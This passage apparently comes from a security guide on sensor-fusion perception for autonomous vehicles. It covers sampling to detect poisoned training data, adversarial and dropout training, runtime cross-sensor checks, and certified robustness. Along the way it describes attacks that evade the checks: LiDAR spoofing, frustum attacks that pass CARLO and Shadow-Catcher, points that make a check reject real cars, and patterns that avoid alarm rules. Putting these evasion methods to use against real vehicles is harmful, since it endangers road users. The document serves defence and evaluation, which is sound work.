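If 0.1% of frames are poisoned, *p* is 0.001. For a 95% chance of sampling at least one poisoned frame, 0.999^*n* must be at most 0.05, so the team needs to review 2,995 frames. At 10 seconds per frame, the review takes a little over 8 hours.

Reviewers will not recognise every poisoned frame they see. If they recognise a share *r* of them, the formula uses *p* × *r* instead of *p*.

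| Share of poisoned frames recognised | Frames needed for a 95% chance | Chance with 2,995 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,995 | 95% |
| 80% | 3,744 | 91% |
| 50% | 5,990 | 78% |
| 10% | 29,956 | 26% |

The team can estimate *r* by secretly adding some poisoned frames to the sample and counting how many the reviewers find. These frames should resemble the attacks in the threat model, because a reviewer who recognises every bright square may still miss a misplaced bounding box on a car.

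The required sample size also depends heavily on how little poison the adversary needs. BadFusion poisoned 15% of its training data. At that rate, 19 random frames give a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one, assuming perfect recognition. But Bansal and colleagues needed only 75 poisoned pairs among 3 million, or 0.0025%, for an attack on CLIP that succeeded 95% of the time. A 95% chance of finding one of those pairs would require a sample of about 120,000, which would take more than 300 hours to review at 10 seconds each. CLIP is a different kind of model, so this does not prove that 75 frames would be enough to poison a fusion detector, but it does mean that a clean sample of 2,995 frames does not guarantee safety.

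Provenance records can make the review more efficient. If all the poison came from one contractor who supplied 5% of the frames, a rate of 0.1% in the whole dataset would be 2% in that contractor's data, and reviewing 149 of the contractor's frames would be enough. The reviewed frames should come from many different drives.

When poisoned frames contain genuine sensor data and correct labels, as with the stickers on parked cars, a reviewer may see nothing wrong in any single frame. The recognition rate is then zero, and reviewing more frames one at a time does not help. The reviewer would have to notice across frames that the same sticker keeps appearing on parked cars and never on moving ones.

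## Training the model so that no single sensor decides

A model trained on clean data can still rely too heavily on one sensor. The camera-radar models that Zhou and colleagues tested, for example, relied too heavily on the camera. Engineers can reduce this reliance by changing how they train the model.

### Equal accuracy, unequal risk

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, use a linear model to explain the problem. Suppose two sensors carry the same signal *s*, and the model computes *w*₁*s* + *w*₂*s*. Any two weights that add up to 1 give the right answer on clean data, including (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). An error of size *e* in the first sensor moves the output by 0.9*e* with the first pair and by 0.5*e* with the second. Training only for accuracy on clean data therefore does not favor the second pair.

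Kim and Ghosh note that one standard way of solving the linear problem splits the weight equally, but a deep network is not guaranteed to do so. An equal split is also not always the safest, because each sensor carries information of its own as well. Suppose the camera supplies one signal with weight 1, the LiDAR another with weight 2, and both carry a shared signal with a total weight of 3. An adversary who can change each of a sensor's signals by up to *e* can move the output by up to *e* times the sum of that sensor's weights.

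| Shared weight (camera, LiDAR) | Camera attacked | LiDAR attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.5*e* | 3.5*e* | 6*e* |
| 2 and 1 | 3*e* | 3*e* | 6*e* |
| 3 and 0 | 4*e* | 2*e* | 6*e* |

The second split has the smallest worst case against a single-sensor attack. The last column is the same for every split, so training against attacks on both sensors together doesn't favor any of them. Kim and Ghosh conclude that joint training can also protect against single-sensor attacks when the sensors' own contributions are fairly balanced, as they are here. But their derivation implies that joint training could just as well end up at 3 and 0.

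Training alternates between clean data and data with noise in one sensor. In each noisy step, the software adds noise to each sensor in turn, finds which one causes the largest loss, and updates the model on that case.

Kim and Ghosh tested this on AVOD with strong random noise in one sensor. For cars of moderate difficulty in KITTI, they measured average precision with the noise in whichever of the two sensors lowered it more. It was 41.8% after ordinary training, 52.7% after training with noise in both sensors at once, and 62.1% after training with noise in only the worst sensor. Precision on clean data fell from 72.7% to 67.1% for these cars but hardly changed for the easy and hard ones.

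Training on random noise does little to prepare a model for an adversary. Park and colleagues tried the same training against their optimised image attacks on AVOD, and the share of vehicles they could hide fell only from 94% to 87%. Adding a fusion layer designed by Kim and Ghosh lowered it to 80%.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training replaces the noise with an attack. If *θ* stands for the model's weights, the goal is:

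min over *θ*: average over (*x*, *y*) of [max over *δ* ∈ Δ of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*)]

The inner maximum is the largest loss an adversary can cause with a change in Δ, the set of changes that the threat model allows. For each batch of training data, the software finds the most harmful change it can, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed data. It has to repeat the search as the model improves, because the old attacks no longer do the most damage.

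In the tests by Park and colleagues, adversarial training cut the success rate to 63% for attacks that hide objects and from 89% to 51% for attacks that invent them. Kim and Ghosh's method with the special layer did better against attacks that invent objects, which succeeded 39% of the time. Both methods lowered accuracy on clean data.

Searching for attacks makes training much slower. A 10-step attack adds about 10 passes through the model for every batch. Attacking three sensors separately and training on the worst case adds about 30, so a detector that normally trains in two days would take about two months. Choosing one sensor per batch, or attacking all three in a single joint search, reduces this to about three weeks.

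### One sensor at a time or all together

Wang, Wu and colleagues trained their camera-LiDAR detectors on attacks against only the camera, only the LiDAR, or both together. Training on attacks against one sensor often failed to protect the detectors even from attacks on that sensor. After training on attacks that could change the whole image, the early-fusion model became more vulnerable to most image attacks, although the late-fusion model became more resistant to whole-image attacks. Training on LiDAR attacks helped against attacks on the whole point cloud.

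Training on attacks against one sensor also tended to make the model more vulnerable to attacks on the other. The two-sensor example suggests why. If only the first sensor gives false readings during training, the safest weights are (0, 1), so an error of *e* in the second sensor moves the output by the full *e*.

Joint training avoided much of this harm, but Wang and colleagues found only a slight gain in robustness. They read Kim and Ghosh as showing that joint training works better than single-sensor training, but Kim and Ghosh found the opposite in their experiment with ordinary fusion layers. The two studies are compatible because they mean different things by single-sensor training. Kim and Ghosh disturbed each sensor in turn, so the model could not learn to rely entirely on the other one. Wang and colleagues attacked the same sensor throughout and did not test adversarial training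 that alternates between sensors, which is the version the linear example supports.

Accuracy on clean data fell in every case. The table shows mAP on KITTI. AVOD's scores are for cars only.

| Attacks used in training | Early-fusion YOLOv4 | AVOD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 0.744 |
| Whole image | 0.411 | 0.685 |
| Image, inside cars' boxes | 0.441 | 0.709 |
| Whole point cloud | 0.398 | 0.653 |
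| Point cloud, inside cars' boxes | 0.412 | 0.699 |
| Both sensors, everywhere | 0.424 | 0.672 |
| Both sensors, inside cars' boxes | 0.446 | 0.713 |

Limiting the training attacks to the areas around cars always reduced accuracy less than allowing them anywhere in the image or point cloud. In joint training, it also usually gave better protection, even against attacks on the whole image or point cloud. On Waymo data, training on whole-image attacks cut the early-fusion model's mAP from 0.361 to 0.200. Wang and colleagues show a model trained this way drawing a far too large box around a car, which makes it less likely to miss part of the car but gives the planner a poor estimate of where the car ends. An unrealistically large Δ can therefore reduce both a detector's accuracy and its resistance to attacks.

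These results come from 202 test frames from Waymo and 118 from KITTI. Wang and colleagues trained on a fast one-step attack but tested with a stronger, multi-step one, so training on an attack that uses more computation might have worked better.

### Attacks that the training left out

Tu and colleagues defended far more successfully against a narrower threat. They trained the MMF detector against their rooftop object, which appears in both the camera and the LiDAR data. To save time, they reused one object throughout training and improved it in five small steps per model update, which added about five passes to each update. On XENITH, the share of attacks that hid a car or created a false one fell from 49.8% to 15.0%, while average precision on clean data fell by only 0.5%.

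Tu and colleagues then added layers that average each image feature with similar features elsewhere, which reduced the attack's success rate to 10.8%. Hidden cars fell from 43.2% to 3.6%, but false cars fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%. They attribute the remaining false cars partly to image features attached to the wrong LiDAR points, which training on attacks does not correct. JPEG compression of the images, a defence that takes less computation, made almost no difference.

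The gain applies to a rooftop object of limited size. Tu and colleagues warn that the protection may not extend to attacks absent from training, such as a pattern on the road or false LiDAR points. A security team can test for this by leaving one type of attack out of training and using it only in the final test. If the model resists the rooftop object but fails against the pattern on the road, the team should report that the training protected it against only that object.

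### Finding the odd one out

Engineers can train the fusion step to leave out a sensor that contradicts the others, instead of making every sensor's features harder to corrupt. Yang, Lin and colleagues did this in their 2021 study with three sources of data per task.

The method leaves the three trained feature extractors unchanged and adds a small "odd-one-out" network. It compares the three sets of features and outputs four probabilities: one for each source being false and one for all three being sound. During training, the software attacks one source at a time, so the correct answer is already known and no human has to label the data.

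The fusion step also has four versions. Three of them each leave out one source, and the fourth uses everything. A gate combines their outputs in proportion to the four probabilities:

*z* = *p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + *p*₃*e*₃ + *p*₄*e*₄

Here *e*₁ is the result without source 1, and *p*₁ is the probability that source 1 is false. Suppose the detection threshold is 0.5, and an attacked camera lowers a van's score to 0.1 when the model uses all its sources. Without the camera, the score is 1. If the gate gives the result without the camera a weight of 0.9 and the result with all sources a weight of 0.1, the combined score is 0.91 and the model detects the van. If the weights are instead 0.4 and 0.6, the combined score is 0.46 and the model misses it.

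The table shows percentages: accuracy for recognising actions in kitchen videos and for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and average precision for detecting cars. The last column gives the scores of a model that never used the attacked source, which are roughly the best a perfect gate could achieve.

| Task | Attacked source | Ordinary fusion | Odd-one-out | Source left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
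| Kitchen actions | Images | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Kitchen actions | Motion | 0.0 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Kitchen actions | Sound | 0.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| Cars | Camera | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Cars | LiDAR depth | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Cars | Stereo depth | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Film reviews | Sound | 56.9 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| Film reviews | Video | 51.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| Film reviews | Text | 39.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

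The attacks were adaptive, so the adversary knew about the gate and could try to deceive it too. On clean data, accuracy rose slightly for kitchen actions and film reviews, but precision for cars fell from 93.5% to 90.6%, although the paper's abstract says that clean performance does not suffer. An adaptation of Kim and Ghosh's method did much worse in the same comparison, with 71.4% for cars on clean data and 4.0% with the camera attacked.

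The odd-one-out network identified the attacked source in at least 93% of cases on the driving data but in only 73% to 89% on the kitchen videos. Yang, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the sources overlap. All three sources in the driving data capture the same shapes, while the sound in a kitchen video may carry little information about what the camera should show.

In the driving experiment, the adversary altered one source digitally and left the other two intact. This makes the result harder to apply to a real car, where a pattern in the scene could corrupt both the camera source and the stereo source, because the stereo depth map comes from camera images. The LiDAR would then disagree with the other two, and the gate might exclude it even though it was the only correct source.

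The method requires training fewer parameters than full adversarial training. On the driving task, the researchers trained only 3.3% of the model's parameters. On the kitchen videos they trained 65%, because the fusion network there was larger than the feature extractors. The software still has to compute an attack on each source, and each attack requires passes through the whole model.

### Why two sources are not enough

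As with the two range sensors, a gap between two readings shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. If the camera places a van at 40 m and the LiDAR places it at 50 m, more training cannot resolve the conflict, because a false reading from either sensor can produce the same pair.

A network might still detect that an attacked image looks unnatural. That clue comes from the image, not from the disagreement between the sensors, and an adversary who knows about it can look for a change that avoids it. Without that clue, the model can resolve the disagreement only with a third independent source, a reliable earlier position for the van, or a reason to consider one sensor harder to attack.

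### Modality preference

A model may rely on one source because that source was easier to learn from. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, describe how a jointly trained model learns little from the other sources once the preferred one predicts the label well. Preference depends on how useful a source is on clean data, so the model can prefer the source that is easiest to attack.

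They measure the resulting weakness with a "vulnerability indicator" for each source. It is the product of *c*, the weight that the final classifier gives to the source's evidence, and *τ*, the most that this evidence can change per unit of change in the input. If the correct class leads the runner-up by a score of *M*, then:

smallest change to one source that alters the answer ≥ *M* / (*c* × *τ*)

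Suppose *M* is 3, and the indicator is 6 for sound and 1.5 for video. No change smaller than 0.5 to the sound, or smaller than 2 to the video, can alter the answer. Halving the indicator for sound raises the 0.5 limit to 1.

In the first of two training steps, the model learns its task with an extra penalty that strengthens whichever source separates the classes least clearly, so that source has to become useful on its own. The second step adjusts only the weights given to the sources, to raise the guaranteed limit.

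Yang, Wei and colleagues tested the procedure on short videos with sound. The table shows the share of videos classified correctly when one source was attacked or missing. Gradient Blending is an earlier method for balancing how fast a model learns from each source.

| Training | Clean | Video attacked | Sound attacked | Video missing | Sound missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.643 | 0.616 | 0.110 | 0.480 | 0.230 |
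| Gradient Blending | 0.704 | 0.656 | 0.157 | 0.483 | 0.430 |
| Adversarial | 0.656 | 0.632 | 0.369 | 0.482 | 0.262 |
| Two-step | 0.758 | 0.682 | 0.327 | 0.560 | 0.591 |
| Two-step and adversarial | 0.762 | 0.698 | 0.464 | 0.547 | 0.626 |

The ordinary model depended on sound and failed almost completely when an attack changed the sound. The two-step procedure tripled accuracy under that attack. It also improved accuracy on clean data, which adversarial training of fusion detectors usually reduces. But on a second dataset, UCF101, the two-step procedure alone raised accuracy under a strong attack on both sources only from 0.431 to 0.433.

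The theory assumes that each source has its own encoder and that a linear classifier then adds up their evidence. In a transformer that mixes the sources earlier, the researchers could use only the first step, and accuracy under an attack on both sources rose from 0.326 to 0.340. A mid-level fusion detector also mixes its features well before the final output, so the large gains on short videos are weak evidence that the method would help the delivery van.

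### Missing data and false data

Modality dropout is a simpler way to reduce dependence on one source. For each training example, the software blanks one source with a set probability, such as 20%, and the model has to find the objects from the remaining sources. This adds almost no computation to training.

In the linear example, dropout favours balanced weights. With weights of (0.9, 0.1), blanking the first sensor reduces the output from *s* to 0.1*s*, whereas with (0.5, 0.5), blanking either sensor reduces it to 0.5*s*.

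Dropout can teach a deep network to handle a missing camera perfectly without making it any safer against a false camera reading. The network can learn to recognise a blank image and give the LiDAR a weight of 1 in that case, while still giving the camera 0.9 and the LiDAR 0.1 whenever the camera supplies a picture. A false reading then still moves the output by 0.9*e*. Dropout prepares the network for only one kind of corrupted input, a blank image, but an adversary can choose the most damaging input within the budget.

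Results from Yang, Wei and colleagues show that coping with a missing input and resisting an attack on it are separate abilities, although none of the methods in their table is modality dropout. The Gradient Blending model classified 43% of videos correctly without sound but only 16% when an attack changed the sound. The adversarially trained model classified 26% correctly without sound and 37% under attack. A good score with the camera unplugged is therefore no evidence that a model resists adversarial patches, so a team has to test for both.

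### Current bird's-eye-view detectors

Most of these training results come from older detectors such as AVOD and MMF. There is much less evidence for detectors that put all features on a common bird's-eye-view grid.

*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) describes a quick form of adversarial training for such detectors. The researchers further trained existing models, including BEVFormer, on 500 examples containing their adversarial camouflage. This restored much of the accuracy lost to the camouflage. The test examples used different camera arrangements but the same method of attack, so the result does not show how well the models would perform against another kind of pattern. The models used only cameras, so the result also does not show whether the extra training would have made a LiDAR input more vulnerable, as it did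 for Wang and colleagues.

*Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module, with 3.3 million parameters, after the fusion step in camera-LiDAR detectors. The module evens out unusual feature values, suppresses areas of the grid that a failing sensor has degraded, and restores weakened signals. A company could add it to an existing detector without redesigning the model. On nuScenes it improved mAP by 4.4% in low light and 1.2% when cameras dropped out. These are accidental faults, so the improvements do not show that the module would detect a deliberate attack.

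No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to apply adversarial training to a current camera-LiDAR bird's-eye-view detector. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey from May 2026, lists a 2022 study, probably a later version of the work by Wang and colleagues, as its example of adversarial training for fusion detectors. A company that wants to protect a current detector this way would have to run the experiment itself.

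### Choosing a method

The threat model narrows the choice most.

| Main threat | Method to try first | Extra training cost | Clean-accuracy loss in published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor goes dark | Modality dropout | Very low | Depends on the model; measure it |
| One of three independent sources gives false data | Odd-one-out gate | An attack on each source, but sometimes few parameters to train | 2.9 points for cars; none on two other tasks |
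| A known type of object or patch | Adversarial training on that type | About five extra passes per update | 0.5% for the rooftop object |
| Either of two sensors gives false data | Adversarial training that attacks each in turn | About 10 to 20 extra passes per update | Not established for attacks |

The delivery van has three sensors for detecting objects, so it could use an odd-one-out gate. But its threat model also includes one person tampering with the camera and the LiDAR during the same stop. If both then show the same false scene, the gate may exclude the radar. The company would have to include attacks on both sensors together in training, and even then the model would need some information that favors the radar over the other two.

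The company should also decide before training how much accuracy it can give up, because the loss affects every trip the van makes. Suppose robust training raises the share of pedestrians missed in ordinary traffic from 1% to 1.5%, and lowers the share missed under attack from 90% to 40%. The van then misses fewer pedestrians overall only if attacks affect more than about 1% of its encounters with them. This comparison may understate the value of the defence because it counts all encounters equally, while an adversary can choose the moment when a missed pedestrian does the most harm. It still gives the company a reason to reject a method that protects well against a rare attack but makes the van noticeably worse the rest of the time.

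## Checking sensors against each other in operation

Training can't prepare a model for every attack, so a vehicle also needs to check for false data while driving. This runtime check works alongside the detector and raises an alarm when the data contradict each other or the laws of physics.

There are three kinds of check. A cross-sensor check compares what different sensors measured at the same place and time. A temporal check compares the newest data with the previous few frames, since a parked car should not vanish or jump 5 m sideways between frames. A physical check tests whether the measurements could have come from a solid object, which blocks LiDAR beams, leaving a shadow behind it, and moves at a plausible speed. This check can work with a single sensor.

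*On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) reviewed nine defences, six of which were checks like these. All six only detect an attack, so the designer still has to decide what the vehicle does after an alarm.

### From measurements to a score

A cross-sensor check usually takes five steps:

1. Shift all the data to the same moment, allowing for the vehicle's own motion.
2. Convert the positions to a common frame. To place a LiDAR point *p* in the camera image, the software calculates (*a*, *b*, *c*) = *K*(*Rp* + *t*), where *R* and *t* describe how the LiDAR sits relative to the camera and *K* describes the camera's optics. The point falls on pixel (*a*/*c*, *b*/*c*).
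3. Match the objects. If only one sensor detected an object and the other had a clear view of the same place, treat that as a contradiction.
4. For each matched pair, divide every difference by *σ*, its standard deviation in ordinary driving, and add the squares: score = Σ (difference / *σ*)².
5. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the camera places a van at 40 m and the LiDAR places it at 30 m, with bearings that differ by 0.2 degrees. *σ* is 4 m for distance, because camera distances are imprecise, and 0.3 degrees for bearing. The score is (10/4)² + (0.2/0.3)², or about 6.7. If ordinary errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a threshold of 13.8 gives a false alarm in 0.1% of comparisons. The van passes the check although the two distances are 10 m apart, and the frustum attack exploits this tolerance for distance errors.

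Radar measures distance much more precisely. If it also places the van at 40 m, and *σ* for the difference between radar and LiDAR is 0.5 m, their 10 m difference alone scores (10/0.5)², or 400.

Real errors rarely follow a bell curve, so the team should set the threshold from recorded drives. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 independent frames without an alarm, and collecting them takes much more than five minutes of driving.

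Ordinary detection mistakes also make the sensors appear to contradict each other. LIFE, a 2021 method that checks camera and LiDAR data against each other, has a high false-alarm rate, which Zhang, Jin and colleagues attribute to errors by either detector. Such errors are common for distant objects.

### CARLO and beams that pass through a car

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) introduces CARLO, a check based on the fact that a solid car blocks LiDAR beams. The strongest spoofers at the time could inject about 200 points, while a real car 5 to 10 m away returns about 2,000 on average in the KITTI dataset, according to *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020). A fake car at that distance is therefore mostly gaps, and many genuine beams pass through it.

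CARLO first takes the points in the cone running from the LiDAR through the detected box and calculates what share of them lie behind the box. This takes about 5 ms. If the result is unclear, CARLO divides the box into 25 cm cells and calculates what share of the cells the beams crossed without hitting anything. The second test is more reliable but takes about 100 ms per vehicle. Using it only when necessary brings the average down to 8.5 ms.

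Sun and colleagues placed fake cars 5 to 8 m ahead in KITTI recordings. The CARLO defence reduced the attack success rate from more than 95% to about 5.5% on average. They also tried an adaptive attack meant to shrink the fake car's box so that less of it would be empty. The attack failed, but this was a fairly weak test because the optimiser could only move or transform all the false points together, which barely changed the size of the box.

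### Shadow-Catcher and the gap behind an object

Hau and colleagues' check, Shadow-Catcher, looks at the ground behind an object. A real object blocks the beams that would have reached this ground, leaving a region with no points. If the LiDAR is at height *H*, and an object of height *h* is at distance *d*, the length of the shadow is:

*l* = *d* × *h* / (*H* − *h*)

With the LiDAR mounted 2 m above the ground, a car 1.5 m high and 8 m away leaves a shadow 24 m long. Hau and colleagues checked 607 objects in KITTI by hand and found shadows behind 597 of them.

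The software looks for points in the lowest 20 cm of the expected shadow. A few stray points are normal near the edges, so it gives more weight to points near the shadow's centre line or close to the object. If the weighted score exceeds 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, it treats the shadow as suspicious. A second stage separates fake objects from real ones whose shadows contain false points.

The first stage detected 94% of fake cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and wrongly flagged 6.9% of genuine objects. Hau and colleagues claim protection only up to about 10 m, because beyond that distance an attacker with 200 points could imitate both an object and its shadow.

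### How the frustum attack passed both checks

Hallyburton and colleagues tested the frustum attack against both checks by placing false points 5 to 16 m behind real cars. The real car blocks most of the beams that would otherwise pass through the fake one, so CARLO detects little wrong. The fake car also lies in or near a real shadow. The table shows the share of successful attacks that still worked against each check, and the share of real objects that Shadow-Catcher rejected.

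| Fusion detector | Attacks that passed CARLO | Attacks that passed Shadow-Catcher | Genuine objects rejected by Shadow-Catcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 100% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| Frustum-PointNet | 99.8% | 57.8% | 96.9% |
| AVOD | 100% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| EPNet | 99.9% | 90.5% | 64.4% |

The last column is very different from Shadow-Catcher's original figure of 6.9%. Hallyburton and colleagues explain that the original figure came from settings tuned on the test data and from true boxes instead of a detector's imperfect ones. However, they had to rebuild Shadow-Catcher without its source code, and nearly all their fake cars must have been beyond Shadow-Catcher's 10 m range. The rate for a working system is uncertain, and a buyer should not assume it is 6.9%.

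CARLO is also less effective at a distance. It was almost useless against ordinary fake cars at 30 m, where a real car returns only about 100 lidar points.

Comparing sensors stops careless attacks. When Hallyburton and colleagues placed fake cars without regard to the camera image, three of the four fusion detectors in the table reported them in fewer than about 5% of cases, even without an added check. The exception was EPNet, which reported many nonexistent objects even when it wasn't under attack.

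### Real objects that a check removes or ignores

An adversary can also use a check to hide a real object. Hallyburton and colleagues scattered false points behind genuine cars, so the beams seemed to pass through the cars. With 200 randomly placed points, they made CARLO reject more than 40% of cars at 50 m.

Both CARLO and Shadow-Catcher start from the detector's boxes, so neither can detect an object that has no box. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes an attack that removes genuine LiDAR points instead of adding false ones. CARLO did not prevent this attack and made the detector miss additional objects. The study also examined a defence that starts from the shadows and searches for unlabelled points in front of them, but it also failed, presumably because the attack had removed those points.

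The van should therefore run the comparison in both directions. If the camera detects a pedestrian where the LiDAR has a clear view, a missing LiDAR box should count as a contradiction.

### False objects that move plausibly

*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether clusters of LiDAR points remain coherent from frame to frame. On nuScenes, it detected more than 85% of fake objects with a false-positive rate below 10%, outperforming CARLO.

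An adversary can get past a simpler temporal check by moving the false object smoothly. Hallyburton and colleagues placed ten clusters of 65 false points, each closer than the last, behind a car waiting at a junction. The tracking filter's chi-squared test accepted detections from eight of the ten clusters. After two seconds of attack, the tracker predicted a collision about one second away. In a second scenario, one second of spoofing made the car ahead on a motorway seem to be pulling away, which would cause adaptive cruise control to speed up.

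### Defences from 2025 and 2026

The most complete recent results for fused detectors concern timing attacks. According to *Safety in Embodied AI*, the DejaVu attack reduced a detector's mean average precision (mAP) by 88.5% by delaying the LiDAR data by only one frame. AION, a 2026 defence described in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, learns features that match between the camera and the LiDAR, then searches for the best alignment between the two sequences. Its misalignment score rises if the current image fits an older LiDAR frame better than the current one.

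AION's average AUROC on KITTI and nuScenes was about 0.95 whether the attack affected the camera or the LiDAR, so an attacked sample scored higher than a clean one in about 95% of random pairs. This is a good result, but it does not show how AION would perform at the low false-alarm rate that a vehicle needs. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of clean samples would detect about 75% of the attacks, and one that gave false alarms on 0.1% would detect only about 22%.

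*Safety in Embodied AI* lists two other defences from 2025 and 2026 for systems that combine modalities. BlueSuffix protects vision-language models from harmful prompts. El-Fatyany's *A robust multi-sensor fusion model against adversarial patch attack* (2026) cleans each sensor's data before fusion to keep a patch in the camera image from corrupting the shared features. The survey calls this input moderation and names nuScenes and KITTI as the datasets, but gives no results to show how well the method works.

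Unlike a consistency check, cleaning changes each input without comparing it with anything. An adversary who knows the cleaning step can look for a patch that still works after cleaning.

Zhou and colleagues recommend cross-sensor checks and a fallback mode for camera-radar systems, but did not test them. There is still little evidence that a general runtime check works for a fused detector.

### False alarms per hour

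At 10 frames per second, a detector processes 36,000 frames an hour. If the check raises a false alarm in 0.1% of frames, it raises 36 an hour, or one every 100 seconds.

Published false-alarm rates are often much higher. Shadow-Catcher's 6.9% rate applies to each object, so with five genuine objects in range, its first stage would wrongly flag about 3.5 objects every second. The second stage would correct some of these mistakes.

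The simplest remedy is to respond only after three consecutive alarms. If errors were independent, a false run of three would occur about once in 28,000 hours:

0.001³ × 36,000 = 0.000036 per hour

But the errors are not independent. A pedestrian standing in front of a lorry can confuse a shadow check for as long as they stand there. Suppose a false alarm in one frame has an 80% chance of being followed by another in the next. The 36 false alarms then form about seven runs an hour, and 64% of them last at least three frames, so the rule would leave between four and five false alarms an hour.

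Requiring three alarms in a row also delays the response. The third frame comes 0.2 s after the first, and in that time a car at 100 km/h travels about 5.6 m and the delivery van, at 10 m/s, travels 2 m. The delay is longer if the check misses some attacked frames. If it has a 60% chance of detecting each attacked frame, independently of the others, three alarms in a row take about nine frames on average.

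If the system responds only after alarms in three consecutive frames, an adversary who knows this can avoid a response by repeatedly attacking for two frames and pausing for one. Responding to three alarms in any five frames would catch that pattern but would also cause more false alarms.

### After the alarm

The mildest response is to give the suspect source less weight, which helps only if the check has identified the right sensor. In the example of the two range sensors, sensor A has a weight of 0.8. If the software raises A's assumed standard deviation from 1 m to 4 m, the weight drops to 0.2, and a false shift of 3 m in A moves the estimate by 0.6 m instead of 2.4 m. But if the false shift is in B instead, the same change raises the error from 0.6 m to 2.4 m.

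Excluding a source completely carries the same risk and also removes useful data. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) note in *SB-BEVFusion* that bird's-eye-view fusion detectors perform much worse when camera or LiDAR data are missing or corrupted. In the delivery van, excluding the LiDAR would also remove the main check on a false satellite position. The company should test each reduced set of sensors before letting the van drive with it.

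The van can slow down without knowing which source is false. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s but only about 3 m from 5 m/s, so slowing down gives it more time to collect evidence. On a fast road, though, slowing suddenly can cause a rear-end collision.

Handing over control requires a person who is ready to take it. The delivery van has no driver, and a remote operator may see the same false images as the detector. A person who receives several false alarms an hour may also stop taking them seriously. In a 2025 study of driver-assistance software under patch attacks, described in *Safety in Embodied AI*, Chen and colleagues found it necessary to examine conflicts between automatic and human interventions.

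Stopping is dangerous in some places. In a simulation by Hallyburton and colleagues, Baidu Apollo responded to a false object by braking hard and stopping in the middle of its lane. If every alarm stops the van, an adversary only has to make one sensor disagree with the others, which is usually much easier than deceiving the whole fusion system. The adversary could stop a van to rob it, or stop several to block a road.

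An adversary can also trigger repeated alarms to prepare for another attack. If the company responds to a week of unexplained stops by raising the alarm threshold, the adversary can make larger changes without triggering an alarm.

It makes sense for the delivery van to slow down at the first confirmed alarm and to exclude a source only when at least two independent sources contradict it. If the van can't tell which sources are reliable, it should pull over at the nearest safe place, unless there may be something directly ahead. If alarms recur at the same spot, someone should inspect the road before the company changes the threshold.

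### When all the sensors agree

Agreement between sensors is useful evidence only if an attack would probably have caused disagreement. The panels that Zhu and colleagues tested made the camera, LiDAR and radar all miss a parked car in 90% of frames. On an empty road, all three would report no car in nearly 100% of frames. Agreement that there is no car is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely on an empty road as in front of the hidden car, so it is almost no evidence that the road is empty.

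The same can happen with objects that do not exist. In a digital simulation, Khan and colleagues combined an infrared laser with LiDAR spoofing to create false objects that the fusion system reported with high confidence.

A temporal check may not help either, because an object already in place appears in earlier frames too. The vehicle would need a source the object does not affect, such as a roadside sensor viewing the parked car from the other side.

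## Proving how much manipulation the system can withstand

Runtime checks and attack tests leave the same doubt: an attack that nobody has tried might still work. A certificate removes this doubt for a limited set of attacks. It is a proof that, for one input *x*, no change *δ* within the budget Δ can alter the output:

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every *δ* in Δ

The proof covers every attack within the budget, including ones nobody has invented yet, but not larger changes. It also applies only to the specific input *x*, so certifying 90 of 100 test scenes doesn't guarantee that the system will withstand an attack on the next street the van drives down.

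Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the output is both correct and provably unchanged. The measure includes correctness because an output can be unchanged and still wrong, as when a detector misses a pedestrian both with and without an attack.

Failing to find an attack proves much less than a certificate does, because the search may have been poor, as it was with the genetic algorithm in the dented traffic cone tests. The true worst-case score lies between the certified score and the score under the strongest attack found. If those two scores are far apart, either the attack was weak or the proof was too cautious.

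### Voting on small samples

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, certify models that combine two or more modalities. They treat each input as a collection of elements, such as pixels or video frames. The adversary may change a set number of elements in each modality, by any amount. The method has four steps:

1. Pick a few elements at random from each modality, discard the rest, and run the model on this sample.
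2. Repeat this many times and count each answer as a vote. The most common answer is the output.
3. Calculate the chance that a sample contains no altered elements. On such a clean sample, the model gives the same answer as before the attack.
4. Assume that the adversary controls all the other votes, and check whether the leading answer still wins.

Suppose a modality has 100 elements, each sample contains 10 of them, and the adversary has altered 5. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* elements from *n*, the chance of a clean sample is:

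C(95, 10) / C(100, 10) ≈ 0.584

The other 41.6% of samples are contaminated. In the worst case, all of them voted for the leading answer before the attack and now vote for the runner-up. The leader loses 41.6 percentage points and the runner-up gains the same amount, so the leader is safe only if it was ahead by more than about 83 points. A vote of 92% to 8% would be just enough.

If the adversary also alters 5 of 100 elements in a second modality, both parts of the sample have to be clean. The chance of that is 0.584 × 0.584, or 0.341, so the leader would need a margin of 2 × 0.659, or about 1.32. No margin can exceed 1, so a certificate is impossible. Sampling only 3 elements from each modality would lower the required margin to 0.53, but would also give the model much less data.

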